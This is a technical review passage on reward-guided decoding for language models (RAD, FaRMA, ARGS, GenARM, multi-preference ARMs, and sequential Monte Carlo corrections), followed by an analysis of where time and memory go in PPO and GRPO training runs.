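Troshin and colleagues show that when several texts share a prefix, the score that minimises the loss is a weighted average of their labels. RAD's target is therefore a mean over the training data, like Nikulkov's, but it gives more weight to shorter texts. This is because dividing by $S$ gives each text the same total weight, so a given prefix gets a larger share of that weight in a short text than in a long one. For example, two texts might share their first two tokens, where one has four tokens and a label of 1 and the other has nine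 tokens and a label of 0. The weights on the shared prefix are then 2/10 and 2/45, so the best score is 0.82 instead of the unweighted mean of 0.5.

During decoding, RAD multiplies the scores by a weight and adds them to the base model's logits for the top $k$ tokens, so a larger weight steers the text more strongly. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, RAD reduced toxicity more than the other guided-decoding methods that Deng and Raffel tested, and did about as well as methods that retrain the language model.

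### A maximum over the whole vocabulary

Rashid and colleagues train FaRMA to make the score of a prefix equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. Ten candidates may be enough for decoding, but this target requires a score for every token in the vocabulary. A prefix scorer would have to process each extension as a separate input. For a 50-token response and a vocabulary of 50,000, that would be 2.5 million inputs, and the scores would be out of date after each update to the network's weights. FaRMA uses the architecture of a causal language model, so one pass over the response gives the maximum at every position.

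Training alternates between two losses, each computed on its own small batch. The first is the Bradley–Terry loss on finished responses. The score of a finished response is the network's output for its last token, given everything before it. The second uses prefixes of preferred responses:

$$L_b = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(V(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \max_{v}\, V(v \mid x, y_{\le i})\Big)^2.$$

Suppose the network is given "No, toxic" as an answer to the bleach question. At the position before "toxic", it gives that word a score of 1.2. At the next position, its highest score is 1.8, for "gas". The loss is 0.18. Training treats the 1.8 as a fixed target, as in the reinforcement-learning method Q-learning, and moves the score of "toxic" up towards it. A later update can then raise the score of "No" towards the new score of "toxic". Information about the ending thus passes back through the response one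 token at a time, although an update for one prefix also affects similar prefixes, because they share the network's weights.

The second loss doesn't use the preferences, and a network could minimise it by giving every token the same score. All the differences between good and bad responses therefore come from the first loss, which directly trains only the outputs for the last tokens of the two responses. However, the maximum includes thousands of tokens that never follow the prefix in the training data. If one of them happens to have too high a score, the second loss copies the error to the token before it, and nothing in the data corrects it. Prefixes of real responses are at least plausible text, where a pretrained network is most likely to generalise sensibly.

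### Why two sets of timings disagree

Rashid and colleagues report the following averages for summaries of Reddit posts. The time is for 100 responses.

| Method | Model calls per response | Minutes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 656.69 | 32 | 1.46 |
| FaRMA | 106.54 | 5 | 2.05 |

FaRMA was more than six times as fast. Its higher reward can't be attributed to the architecture, since the two reward models also had different training losses.

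Xu and colleagues timed the generation of 128 tokens and found almost no difference between ARGS and their own vocabulary scorer.

| Method | Seconds for 128 tokens | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 7.28 | 0.057 |
| ARGS | 7.74 | 0.060 |
| CARDS | 87.09 | 0.68 |
| Transfer Q | 130.53 | 1.02 |

The two slow methods do a different kind of work. Transfer Q completes the response for each candidate, and CARDS resamples a stretch of text until a whole-response reward model scores it high enough. But ARGS does the same work in both comparisons, so the software must run it differently in each.

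FaRMA's 106.54 calls fit a response of about 53 tokens, with one call to the base model and one to the reward model for each token. With ten candidates, ARGS makes one call to the base model and ten to the reward model per token, so its 656.69 calls fit a response of about 60 tokens. Rashid and colleagues report 2.99 seconds per response for FaRMA and 19.4 for ARGS, or about 28 and 30 milliseconds per call. Because the time per call is nearly the same, the calls probably ran one after another.

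The published code for ARGS, deeplearning-wisc's *Alignment as Reward-Guided Search*, runs all the candidates through the reward model in one batch. It then keeps the stored results for the chosen candidate and copies them once per candidate for the next step. A GPU that generates text for a single user spends most of each pass reading the model's weights from memory. It reads them once per batch, so ten candidates take little longer than one. If Xu and colleagues had run ten passes one after another with a reward model of similar size, ARGS would have taken several times as long as GenARM instead of 6% longer.

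With batching, ARGS would need only two successive passes per token in the first comparison as well. At 30 milliseconds a pass, a 60-token summary would take about 3.5 seconds, close to FaRMA's 2.99. Most of the sixfold speedup therefore seems to come from running the baseline without batching.

Batching saves much time only while the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity. A server that already combines requests from many users has little left, so scoring ten candidates there would take closer to ten times as long as scoring one. Long texts also cause problems because the cache is copied for each candidate. For such cases, the ARGS code has a mode that splits the candidates into smaller batches and runs them in turn, so forty candidates in batches of ten take four passes. Troshin and colleagues found a prefix scorer slower than a vocabulary scorer when they timed both on one RTX A6000 GPU.

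A vocabulary scorer can also run at the same time as the base model, on a second GPU, because it needs only the prefix. A prefix scorer has to wait for the base model to propose candidates. The ARGS code puts the two models on separate GPUs by default, but they still run one after the other. Running a vocabulary scorer in parallel could nearly halve the time per token when the two models are the same size, a speedup that neither table includes.

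Rashid describes FaRMA's remaining overhead as minor. This is true if the reward model is small, but one as large as the base model still doubles the arithmetic for every token.

### The limit on the table of rewards

The rewards for all prefixes and tokens form a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token. A vocabulary scorer computes this table as a product of two matrices, $R = HU$, where the rows of $H$ are the prefix vectors $h(s)$ and the columns of $U$ are the token vectors $u_a$. Since $H$ has only $d$ columns, the rank of $R$ is at most $d$. In a model with a width of 768, every row of the table is therefore a weighted sum of the same 768 rows, however many prefixes there are. A prefix scorer doesn't have this limit, because the candidate and the prefix interact in every layer.

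Troshin and colleagues build a task that exceeds the limit. A rule allows some combinations of first and last name and blocks others, and the remaining combinations never appear in the data. With three invented names of each kind, the table might look like this.

| | Ash | Bell | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Cleo's row has a zero under Bell, so no multiple of it can give Ben's row. Both have a zero under Ash, so no combination of them can give Ada's. The table therefore has rank 3, whatever the unknown cells contain. With $n$ names of each kind it has rank $n$, even though nearly half of its cells are unknown, so a vocabulary scorer narrower than $n$ can't reproduce it exactly.

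They tested this with 1,024 names and reward models built on GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768. The prefix scorer reached a mean squared error below 0.000005, while the vocabulary scorer stayed above 0.0001. The vocabulary scorer's error is less impressive than it looks, because known zeros outnumber ones by about 512 to 1 and a model that always predicted zero would have an error of only 0.002.

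The limit on rank is strict only for exact rewards, however, and guided decoding often works without them. It mostly requires the right token to score above its rivals, which takes far less width. Suppose each first name and its matching last name have the same vector, a point on a circle that no other pair shares. The dot product of two such vectors is largest when they coincide, so a width of 2 is enough to rank the correct last name first for any number of names. The margin over the nearest rival shrinks as names are added and the points get closer together, and restoring it requires longer vectors.

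### How much rank real data needs

Troshin and colleagues then examined the data that RAD uses for toxicity and sentiment. Most prefixes in it occur only once, with a single next token. Each of these prefixes gives a row with one known cell, and if the rest of the row is filled with the same number, all of these rows together have rank 1. For prefixes with two or more known continuations, they searched for low-rank matrices that matched the known cells. The table gives the mean squared errors, where rank 0 means predicting zero everywhere.

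| Rank | Toxicity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.49 |
| 255 | 0.000034 | 0.00034 |
| 511 | 0.0000077 | 0.000097 |
| 767 | 0.00000047 | 0.00000066 |

A rank of 256, including the one dimension reserved for prefixes with a single continuation, is enough to fit both datasets closely. But data with so many empty cells is easy to fit, and the known cells could fit a low-rank table even if the true rewards of all the untried tokens did not.

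A second measurement partly addresses this. Troshin and colleagues used a trained prefix scorer to score every token in the vocabulary after randomly chosen prefixes, then estimated the rank of the resulting table. The rank tended to stay below the model's width, even though the prefix scorer could have learnt a table of higher rank. However, it had been trained on the same sparse data. They call for further work on whether some kinds of toxicity need a higher rank.

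### Teaching a vocabulary scorer from a prefix scorer

If the prefix scorer's table has low rank, a vocabulary scorer should be able to copy it. Troshin and colleagues built one, RAD-Q, whose score has two parts:

$$r(a \mid s) = w \cdot h(s) + h(s) \cdot W e_a.$$

The first part rates the prefix, and the second gives the change due to token $a$. The vector $e_a$ is the token's frozen pretrained embedding, and $W$ is a learned matrix shared by all tokens. This design may help with the problem that Razin and colleagues found, where a model that learned that "No" beats "Yes" learned nothing about "Never". If "No" and "Never" have similar embeddings, a change to $W$ that raises the score of one should also raise the score of the other. Troshin and colleagues froze the embeddings hoping that the model would generalise better to unseen tokens, but they didn't test that choice separately.

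The first part, the prefix's own score, is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which token guided decoding chooses. It matters in training, where each position has a target for only one token. To keep the other tokens' scores from drifting, an extra loss picks a random token at each position and pulls its change from the prefix's score towards zero. A token the reward model has learnt nothing about then gets the prefix's score, and guidance does not change the base model's preferences. Without this loss, the guided text was slightly less fluent.

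RAD-Q has two versions, one trained on the original labels and the other on the scores of a trained RAD model. In the detoxification test, GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts. At each level of toxicity, the text was about as fluent with the version trained on RAD's scores as with RAD itself, and slightly less fluent with the version trained on labels. The results were similar when a reward model based on TinyLlama guided Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On sentiment, the version trained on RAD's scores did slightly better than RAD.

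Troshin and colleagues suggest that the prefix scorer's scores make better training targets than the labels because they are consistent. A short, common opening appears in many comments with different labels, so a model trained on the labels has to learn their average. The trained prefix scorer has already learned it and gives one score for each prefix and token. This method requires an extra round of training, after which decoding needs only one reward-model pass per token.

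Toxicity and sentiment are easy cases, because a single word often determines them and its effect depends little on context. If each token had the same reward after every prefix, the table would have rank 1. Other tasks may be harder. Troshin and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Han and colleagues in which prefix scorers did better than vocabulary scorers on language tasks.

### What GenARM's theorem leaves out

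The limit also applies to autoregressive reward models (ARMs). Xu and colleagues proved that log-probabilities can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. Troshin and colleagues accept the proof but object that it assumes a network that can produce any set of logits, which a real output layer of limited width can't do. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every cell in a row, which raises the rank by at most 1. An ARM with a width of 4,096, like the 7-billion-parameter Llama models, can therefore only represent tables of rank 4,097 or less, even though the full table has 32,000 columns and an astronomical number of rows.

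Ordinary language models have the same limit, but they still learn which last name follows which first name for far more than 4,096 people. They can do this because they only have to make the right name much more probable than the others. An ARM built on such a model can presumably do the same for rewards. The limit is more likely to matter when the size of a reward is important and depends on the exact pairing of prefix and token. Troshin and colleagues' measurements don't cover the broader preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness on which Xu and colleagues trained their ARM.

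## How well does an autoregressive reward model steer generation, and where does its guarantee stop?

GenARM steers a frozen base model by multiplying two next-token probabilities. At each position, the software takes the base model's probability for every token, multiplies it by the ARM's probability to the power $1/\beta$, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{dec}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\, \pi_r(a \mid s)^{1/\beta}}{\rho(s)}, \qquad \rho(s) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid s)\, \pi_r(v \mid s)^{1/\beta}.$$

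In the bleach example with four possible answers, the base model opens with "No" 60% of the time, and the ideal ARM gives "No" a probability of 88%. Under the rule, the response opens with "No" 92% of the time when beta is 1 and 80% when beta is 2. A very low probability under either model can rule out a token.

The rule changes the generated text even if the ARM has learnt no preferences. In their dialogue tests, Xu and colleagues trained the ARM from a copy of the base model. At a beta of 1, an untrained copy would square the base model's probabilities and rescale them, turning 60% and 40% into 69% and 31%. This is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which can improve responses without any preference data. Using the untrained copy as a control would separate this effect from that of the learnt preferences.

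### Dialogue judged by GPT-4

Xu and colleagues generated responses of up to 128 tokens to 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and an ARM of the same size. GPT-4 scored the responses in pairs. The table gives the first method's results in percent.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM against DPO | 48.00 | 6.89 | 45.11 |
| GenARM against CARDS | 54.67 | 5.22 | 40.11 |
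| GenARM against ARGS | 65.33 | 8.22 | 26.44 |
| GenARM against Transfer Q | 66.22 | 5.89 | 27.89 |
| CARDS against DPO | 37.89 | 8.11 | 54.00 |
| Transfer Q against DPO | 31.00 | 5.44 | 63.56 |
| ARGS against DPO | 24.44 | 4.89 | 70.67 |

GenARM was the only guided-decoding method to match DPO, which retrains the base model. Its 2.9-point lead over DPO is about half a standard error with 300 prompts, so the result is a tie. GenARM's lead over ARGS is far too large to be chance. Transfer Q might have done better with full completions, because the tested implementation sampled only 20 new tokens per candidate and scored the unfinished text.

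GenARM and DPO also had different penalties for diverging from the base model. If the ARM is perfectly trained, its training scale of 0.05 and a decoding beta of 1 give a total beta of 0.05. DPO used 0.1, so GenARM could diverge further from the base model.

### A 7-billion-parameter ARM steering a 70-billion-parameter model

An ARM can be smaller than the model it steers. Xu and colleagues trained one from Tulu2-7B on UltraFeedback and used it to steer the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Tulu2 models on AlpacaEval 2. They compared the steered models with released versions of the same three models, each trained with DPO at full size. They ran the 70-billion-parameter models at reduced numerical precision to save memory.

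GenARM's results depend on the opponent model used to compute win rates. With Tulu2-7B as the opponent, GenARM beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of the gap in win rate between the untuned model and the DPO model. With GPT-4 as the opponent, it recovered 50% of the gap in raw win rate and over 60% of the gap in length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long responses.

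How GenARM compares with best-of-16 also depends on the opponent. Best-of-16 samples sixteen full responses and keeps the one that a whole-response reward model scores highest. Against Tulu2-7B, GenARM did better than best-of-16. Against GPT-4, GenARM had the higher raw win rate, but best-of-16 had the higher length-controlled win rate, above even that of the 70-billion-parameter DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute best-of-16's length-controlled result to its responses being much shorter than GPT-4's. Length control is supposed to remove the effect of length, so their explanation implies that it overcorrects when the lengths differ a lot. In direct comparisons, GenARM beat best-of-16 at all three model sizes on both measures.

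Best-of-16 also requires sixteen responses from the 70-billion-parameter model, while GenARM requires one, plus a pass of the small ARM for each token, which adds about 10% to the arithmetic. Other guided-decoding methods have done less well against best-of-n. When Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS with best-of-10, GPT-4 preferred PARGS on summaries by 55% to 45%, but it preferred best-of-10 in dialogue by 53% to 36% and on UltraFeedback by 52% to 29%.

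### Several preferences at once

When a user weights several preferences, GenARM combines one ARM per preference, while PARM and UniARM use a single ARM. Two measures summarise how well these methods work. Hypervolume is the size of the region of helpfulness and harmlessness scores that a method's responses match or exceed for at least one setting of the weights. The mean inner product is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for it, averaged over settings.

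Xie and colleagues report the following results for UniARM and the methods compared with it on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. All the ARMs have 7 billion parameters. Rewarded soups and MOD instead fine-tune one copy of the base model per preference, then average the copies' weights (rewarded soups) or combine their outputs (MOD).

| Method | Hypervolume, 7B base | Inner product, 7B base | Hypervolume, 65B base | Inner product, 65B base |
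|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 68.54 | 1.61 | – | – |
| MOD | 88.73 | 2.36 | – | – |
| GenARM | 97.68 | 1.78 | 111.72 | 1.99 |
| PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 | 120.85 | 3.52 |
| UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 | 131.81 | 3.76 |

UniARM with the small base model had a larger hypervolume than PARM with a base model nine times the size, so a better ARM helped more than a larger base model on this task.

The inner products are less reliable. When Lin and colleagues introduced PARM, they measured 0.80 for GenARM with the small base model, less than half of the 1.78 in the table, with the same dataset and models. They allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens and Xie and colleagues allowed 512, which may explain part of the difference. PARM therefore scored 3.2 times as high as GenARM in one paper and 1.5 times as high in the other. The inner product is also just the average weighted reward, so it rises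 whenever the responses score higher, even if they follow the user's chosen balance no more closely.

With three preferences (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), a PARM with 1.1 billion parameters steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to a hypervolume of 82.12, compared with 44.38 for three separate ARMs. Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with 7-billion-parameter ARMs and a 13-billion-parameter Tulu2 model. They report hypervolumes of 97.37 for GenARM, 119.16 for PARM and 125.62 for UniARM. Reward models graded all these responses. Xie and colleagues also used reward models to label their training pairs, so UniARM's scores partly measure how well it matches the reward models used for grading.

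### Evidence from newer models

The text models these ARMs steered all date from 2023, and *LLMdoctor* (2026), which uses GenARM as a baseline, still runs its main HH-RLHF tests on the original LLaMA. Chen and colleagues steered more recent models on questions about images. Their 1.5-billion-parameter ARM improved the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 by 8.6% on MM-Vet, a test of general visual understanding, and by 6.7% on POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image. They found comparable gains for the 27.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-VL2.

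The closest evidence for current text models comes from a different kind of reward model. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with a network that scores the prefix each candidate token would produce. They measured the results with a separate reward model. On 100 AlpacaEval prompts, steering every token raised Qwen3-1.7B's average reward from 1.81 to 5.53, while ARGS instead lowered it to −9.57 and Transfer Q lowered it to −2.94.

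Hu and colleagues got even better results by applying the reward only where the base model's next-token distribution had high entropy, meaning that the probability was spread over several tokens. Results peaked when they steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering more could make the text worse, and when they steered every token, a stronger reward weight sometimes caused a marked drop in quality. They attribute this to noise in the reward model's scores and conflict with the base model's distribution. GenARM also steers every token with an imperfect reward model, so it might also benefit from skipping positions where the base model's distribution has low entropy.

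### Whole responses and single tokens

Xu and colleagues prove that an autoregressive reward model (ARM) can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Multiplying the base model's probability for each complete response by the ARM's, then normalising over all responses, can therefore produce any distribution that a whole-response reward model could. But GenARM normalises after every token, which the theorem doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues took this step from earlier work on decoding from several language models.

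In the bleach example, the step does no harm. The rule gives "No" a probability of 92%, exactly as the best policy does, because the base model splits its probability evenly between two endings after either opening. The next example lacks this symmetry. Responses have two tokens, each either a or b, and beta is 1. The base model is equally likely to start with a or b. After a, it writes a 90% of the time and b 10% of the time. After b, it is equally likely to write a or b.

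| Response | Base model | Exponential of reward | Exact optimum | Token-by-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 45% | 1 | 16% | 28% |
| ab | 5% | 9 | 16% | 28% |
| ba | 25% | 4 | 34% | 22% |
| bb | 25% | 4 | 34% | 22% |

The rule chooses *a* as the first token 56% of the time, but the exact optimum does so only 31% of the time. The ideal ARM sums the exponentials over all endings, which gives 1 + 9 = 10 after *a* and 4 + 4 = 8 after *b*, so it gives *a* a probability of 10/18, or 56%. The rule gives the same probability because the base model is equally likely to start with either token. The exact calculation weights each ending by its probability under the base model, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 after *a* and 4 after *b*, so the probability of *a* is 1.8/5.8, or 31%. The rule chooses *a* too often because the ARM counts the excellent response *ab* in full, although the base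 model writes *b* after *a* only 10% of the time.

The rule is exact at the second token because nothing follows it. When the first token is a, the ARM gives a 10% and b 90%, while the base model gives a 90% and b 10%. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.09 for each token, so both the rule and the exact optimum choose a and b half of the time each. In longer responses, the error can arise at any token except the last.

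The error makes the rule worse under the standard objective. The rule gets an average reward of 1.23 at a divergence of 0.29 from the base model, while the exact optimum gets 1.30 at a divergence of 0.23.

Training the ARM better would not remove the error. To make the rule exact here, the ARM would have to give *a* a probability of 31% at the first token and keep its other probabilities. The response *ab* would then have a probability of 28% under the ARM, and *ba* would have 34%. But *ab* has the higher reward, so the ARM would rank the pair wrongly, and the preference loss would push its probabilities back. One set of token probabilities therefore can't both rank finished responses correctly and steer this base model exactly. Exact steering requires information about how the base model will continue. GenARM leaves this information out so that one ARM can serve many base models.

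### The same gap between two prompts

An ARM is itself a language model, so the problem arises whenever software multiplies the probabilities of two language models. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example with GPT-2 in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They looked for completions that were probable after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions and scored each by a product normalised at every token and by the product of the two probabilities for the whole completion.

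Token-by-token normalisation favoured "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts, while whole-completion scoring favoured "Carl Sagan". As a check, Chan and colleagues measured how probable each completion was after "My favorite physicist and author is". These probabilities had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-completion scores and 0.090 with the token-by-token scores. The example is small and they chose it to illustrate the problem, but the cause is the same as with a and b. Both models give "a" a high probability at the first step, and token-by-token normalisation doesn't account for how poorly they agree on what follows.

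### Correcting the rule with weighted samples

The rule computes the information needed for a correction and then discards it. In the example, the normaliser $\rho$ at the second token is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after a, and 0.5 after b. A low value means that the two models disagree about the next token. Dividing by $\rho$ hides the disagreement, because the probabilities sum to 1 again. Multiplying the normalisers along a response gives the weight that restores the exact distribution:

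$$w(y) = \prod_t \rho(x, y_{<t}).$$

Of 100 responses generated with the rule, about 56 start with a and have a weight of 0.18 each, and 44 start with b and have a weight of 0.5 each. The first normaliser is the same for all of them, so it cancels. The weighted share that starts with a is 10/(10 + 22), or 31%, as it should be.

Statisticians call this sequential importance sampling. Sequential Monte Carlo adds a selection step during generation. The software writes several responses, called particles, in parallel and updates their weights after each token. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which copies the promising responses and drops the others. Chan and colleagues use ten particles and redraw them when the effective sample size, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, falls below 90% of the number of particles. In the example,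 the effective sample size is 80% of that number, so they would redraw. The final distribution approaches the exact one as the number of particles grows.

An ARM suits this method because $\rho$ is a sum over the whole vocabulary and the ARM scores every token in one pass, so the weights take almost no extra computation. The added computation comes from the extra particles. With a 70-billion-parameter base model and a 7-billion-parameter ARM, ten particles take about 11 times as much arithmetic as one unguided response, which removes most of GenARM's computational advantage over best-of-16.

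Ten particles may also be too few. Chan and colleagues cite a result that, without selection, the required number of samples grows exponentially with the divergence of the exact distribution from the one that generated them. This divergence is 0.12 in the example. If a 128-token response consisted of 64 independent pairs like this one, the divergence would be 7.8, and the method would need about 2,500 samples without selection. Selection reduces this number by correcting each mistake soon after it happens.

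### Looking further ahead

Selection can come too late if the two models disagree only much later in the response. By then, the software may already have dropped the prefixes it should have kept. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, prove that weights based only on the text so far don't generally give the exact distribution over prefixes. An additional factor does. For an ARM it is

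$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\Big[\prod_{i > t} \pi_r(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})^{1/\beta} \;\Big|\; s\Big],$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens in the prefix $s$. This is the ARM's probability for the rest of the response, to the power $1/\beta$, averaged over what the base model would write. In the example it equals the second normaliser, 0.18 after a and 0.5 after b. In longer responses, the software can estimate it by sampling continuations, which brings back the cost of rollouts.

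Markovic-Voronov and colleagues limit that computation by generating text in blocks and sampling continuations only for duplicated particles with low rewards. For each of these particles, their method proposes a new version of the last blocks and uses estimates from the continuations to decide whether to accept it. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8% of HumanEval's programming problems and 78.4% of a set of 500 MATH problems, more than the same model trained with GRPO. The method also sharpens the base model's distribution and chooses among many particles, so these scores don't measure the benefit of the lookahead factor alone.

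Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of more exact sampling, but their results differ. Chan and colleagues combined pairs of prompts or models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. When the probabilities were multiplied, sampling closer to the exact distribution was mostly associated with higher accuracy. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) multiplies the probabilities one model gives an answer after several lines of reasoning. In that experiment, correcting the sampling mostly changed the wording of answers, not how well the model did the task, so the paper keeps the token-by-token rule, which takes less compute. Neither experiment involves an ARM, and the size of the error in GenARM's tests is still unknown.

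A developer could also train a network to predict the lookahead factor, as Zhao and colleagues did in 2024 for a related method. Decoding would then need no rollouts, but each new base model would need its own network, as with Controlled Decoding.

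## Where do time and memory go in a real training run?

A training step of PPO or GRPO has three stages. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, other models or programs score the finished responses, and the training algorithm updates the weights. In PPO, scoring takes three passes over each response. The reward model computes the final reward, the base model supplies the probabilities for the penalty, and the critic predicts the values. PPO then updates both the policy and the critic. GRPO has no critic, so it updates only the policy. DPO generates no responses during training, so each step runs the policy and the base model over stored preference pairs and updates the policy.

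### What each algorithm keeps in memory

In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) count four models for PPO, three for GRPO and two for DPO. The table assumes that every model has 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 GB at 2 bytes each. A model in training also needs memory for each parameter's gradient and for the optimiser's records. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages per parameter. In a common setup, the two averages and a more precise copy of the parameter take 4 bytes each, which adds 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 GB.

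| Algorithm | Models | Weights | Gradients | Optimiser state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic, reward model, base model | 56 GB | 28 GB | 168 GB |
| GRPO | Policy, reward model, base model | 42 GB | 14 GB | 84 GB |
| GRPO with a program as judge and no penalty | Policy | 14 GB | 14 GB | 84 GB |
| DPO | Policy, base model | 28 GB | 14 GB | 84 GB |

The 112 GB difference between PPO and GRPO with a reward model comes entirely from the critic. The same arithmetic applies to models that supply token rewards. A frozen one, like the DPO model in RTO, adds 14 GB. PRIME keeps training its reward model, so that model adds 112 GB, as much as a critic.

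The GPUs don't have to hold everything at once. RLHFuse, the training system described in *Optimizing RLHF Training for Large Language Models with Stage Fusion* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), keeps the frozen models in CPU memory and copies them to the GPUs when needed. But the table leaves out the intermediate results that the update stores and the cache that generation uses. At half a megabyte per token, the earlier figure for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the cache for 1,024 unfinished responses of 1,000 tokens each would take about 500 GB, more than all the PPO entries together.

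### How long each stage takes

In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed GRPO training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 32 GPUs. They used veRL, an open-source training framework, and allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens.

| Task and method of scoring | Generation | Scoring | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, checked by rules | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Code, run on test cases | 66% | 13% | 21% |
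| Questions, scored by a 7-billion-parameter judge | 71% | 7% | 22% |

Other measurements of generation's share vary widely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports 49% on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for code and 91% for mathematics with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% with 32,000. In *TAILROLL* (2026), generation took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in a step, or 62%, also with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The share therefore depends on how long typical responses are, how the software schedules them and how much work the update does, as well as on the limit.

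Much of the generation time is spent waiting for a few long responses. In Gao and colleagues' runs, three quarters of the responses had fewer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. The update can't start until the last response ends, so GPUs that finish early sit idle. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation stage. When Zhong and colleagues trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the longest responses, fewer than 1% of the total, took up more than half of the generation time.

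Gao and colleagues' remedy gives a rough idea of how much time this waiting takes. Their system starts more prompts and more responses than it needs, keeps those that finish first and saves the slow prompts for occasional separate steps. This alone cut training time by 23% with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 32% with 16,000 and 55% with 32,000. Part of the saving comes from training on less text, because keeping the first eight of ten responses to a prompt favours short ones, although Gao and colleagues describe the method as only reordering the prompts. Accuracy on held-out problems was nearly the same as with ordinary training.

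### Why one scoring pass is cheap

Generating a token takes about as much arithmetic as scoring one with a model of the same size. But generation needs a separate pass for each token, and each pass must run after the previous one, while a reward model processes all the tokens of a finished response in one pass.

An A100 GPU reads about 2 terabytes of memory per second, so reading the 14 GB of weights takes 7 milliseconds. Generating a 1,000-token response without batching other responses requires reading the weights 1,000 times, which takes 7 seconds. Scoring the response requires reading the weights once and doing about $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ arithmetic operations, which take about 0.09 seconds at half the GPU's top speed.

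Generating many responses in one batch narrows the gap between generation and scoring, because the responses share each read of the model's weights. At 5,000 tokens a second, the top speed quoted earlier for a full batch, a 1,000-token response takes 0.2 seconds of GPU time, only about twice as long as scoring it. As the shorter responses finish, the batch shrinks, and the GPU time per response rises back towards the 7-second figure. Long responses are therefore the main reason generation takes so much longer than scoring.

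Token rewards that come from the critic or from prefix scores need no extra pass. If a method needs another model as large as the policy, one forward pass by that model would add roughly 7% to the step time. This estimate is based on the runs that Gao and colleagues timed, in which the update took about 22% of the step. It also uses Besta and colleagues' rule that a backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, which makes an update equivalent to three forward passes. DATC's measured overhead, 5.7% to 9.1%, is in the same range.

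### When scoring takes longer than generating

This advantage disappears when the scorer has to generate text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a test in which an ordinary reward model scored 1,000 samples in 18.7 seconds and a text-generating one took 92.5 seconds. In another comparison, one judge model generated a single token per verdict and the other generated about 900.

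*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) trains a model with a judge that grades each response on several criteria. Scoring took 60 seconds per step, longer than the 40 seconds for generation and the 15 for the update. A lighter judge cut scoring to 18 seconds.

Running code, by contrast, is slow because some tests run until they time out. In Gao and colleagues' code task, about 5% of prompts hit the 30-second limit on test execution. These runs earned no reward but delayed the whole stage. After the system shortened generation, scoring's share of training time rose from 13% to nearly 22%. Gao and colleagues therefore lower the limit to 1.5 times the longest run any correct solution has needed, with a minimum of 2 seconds.

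Computing rewards from rollouts can take up nearly all of a training step. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to write short lists of ideas that help a larger, frozen model solve a problem. To score eight lists, the frozen model writes 128 answers for each, and a judge checks all 1,024. A typical step took 413 seconds, with about 300 spent on writing the answers, 85 on judging them, 18 on writing the lists and 10 on the update. Scoring took 93% of the time, so making the small model faster would save little.

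### Scoring while other responses are still unfinished

The reward model can score a response as soon as it ends, even if others in the batch are unfinished. When about 20% of the responses remain, RLHFuse moves them to a few GPUs and uses the other GPUs to run the reward model, base model and critic on the finished ones. This made generation and scoring together 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. RLHFuse also interleaves the updates of the policy and the critic so that each runs during the other's idle time. The two changes together raised the number of responses processed per second by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. The paper's headline speedup, a factor of 3.7, is relative to DeepSpeed-Chat, an older system, and includes many other improvements.

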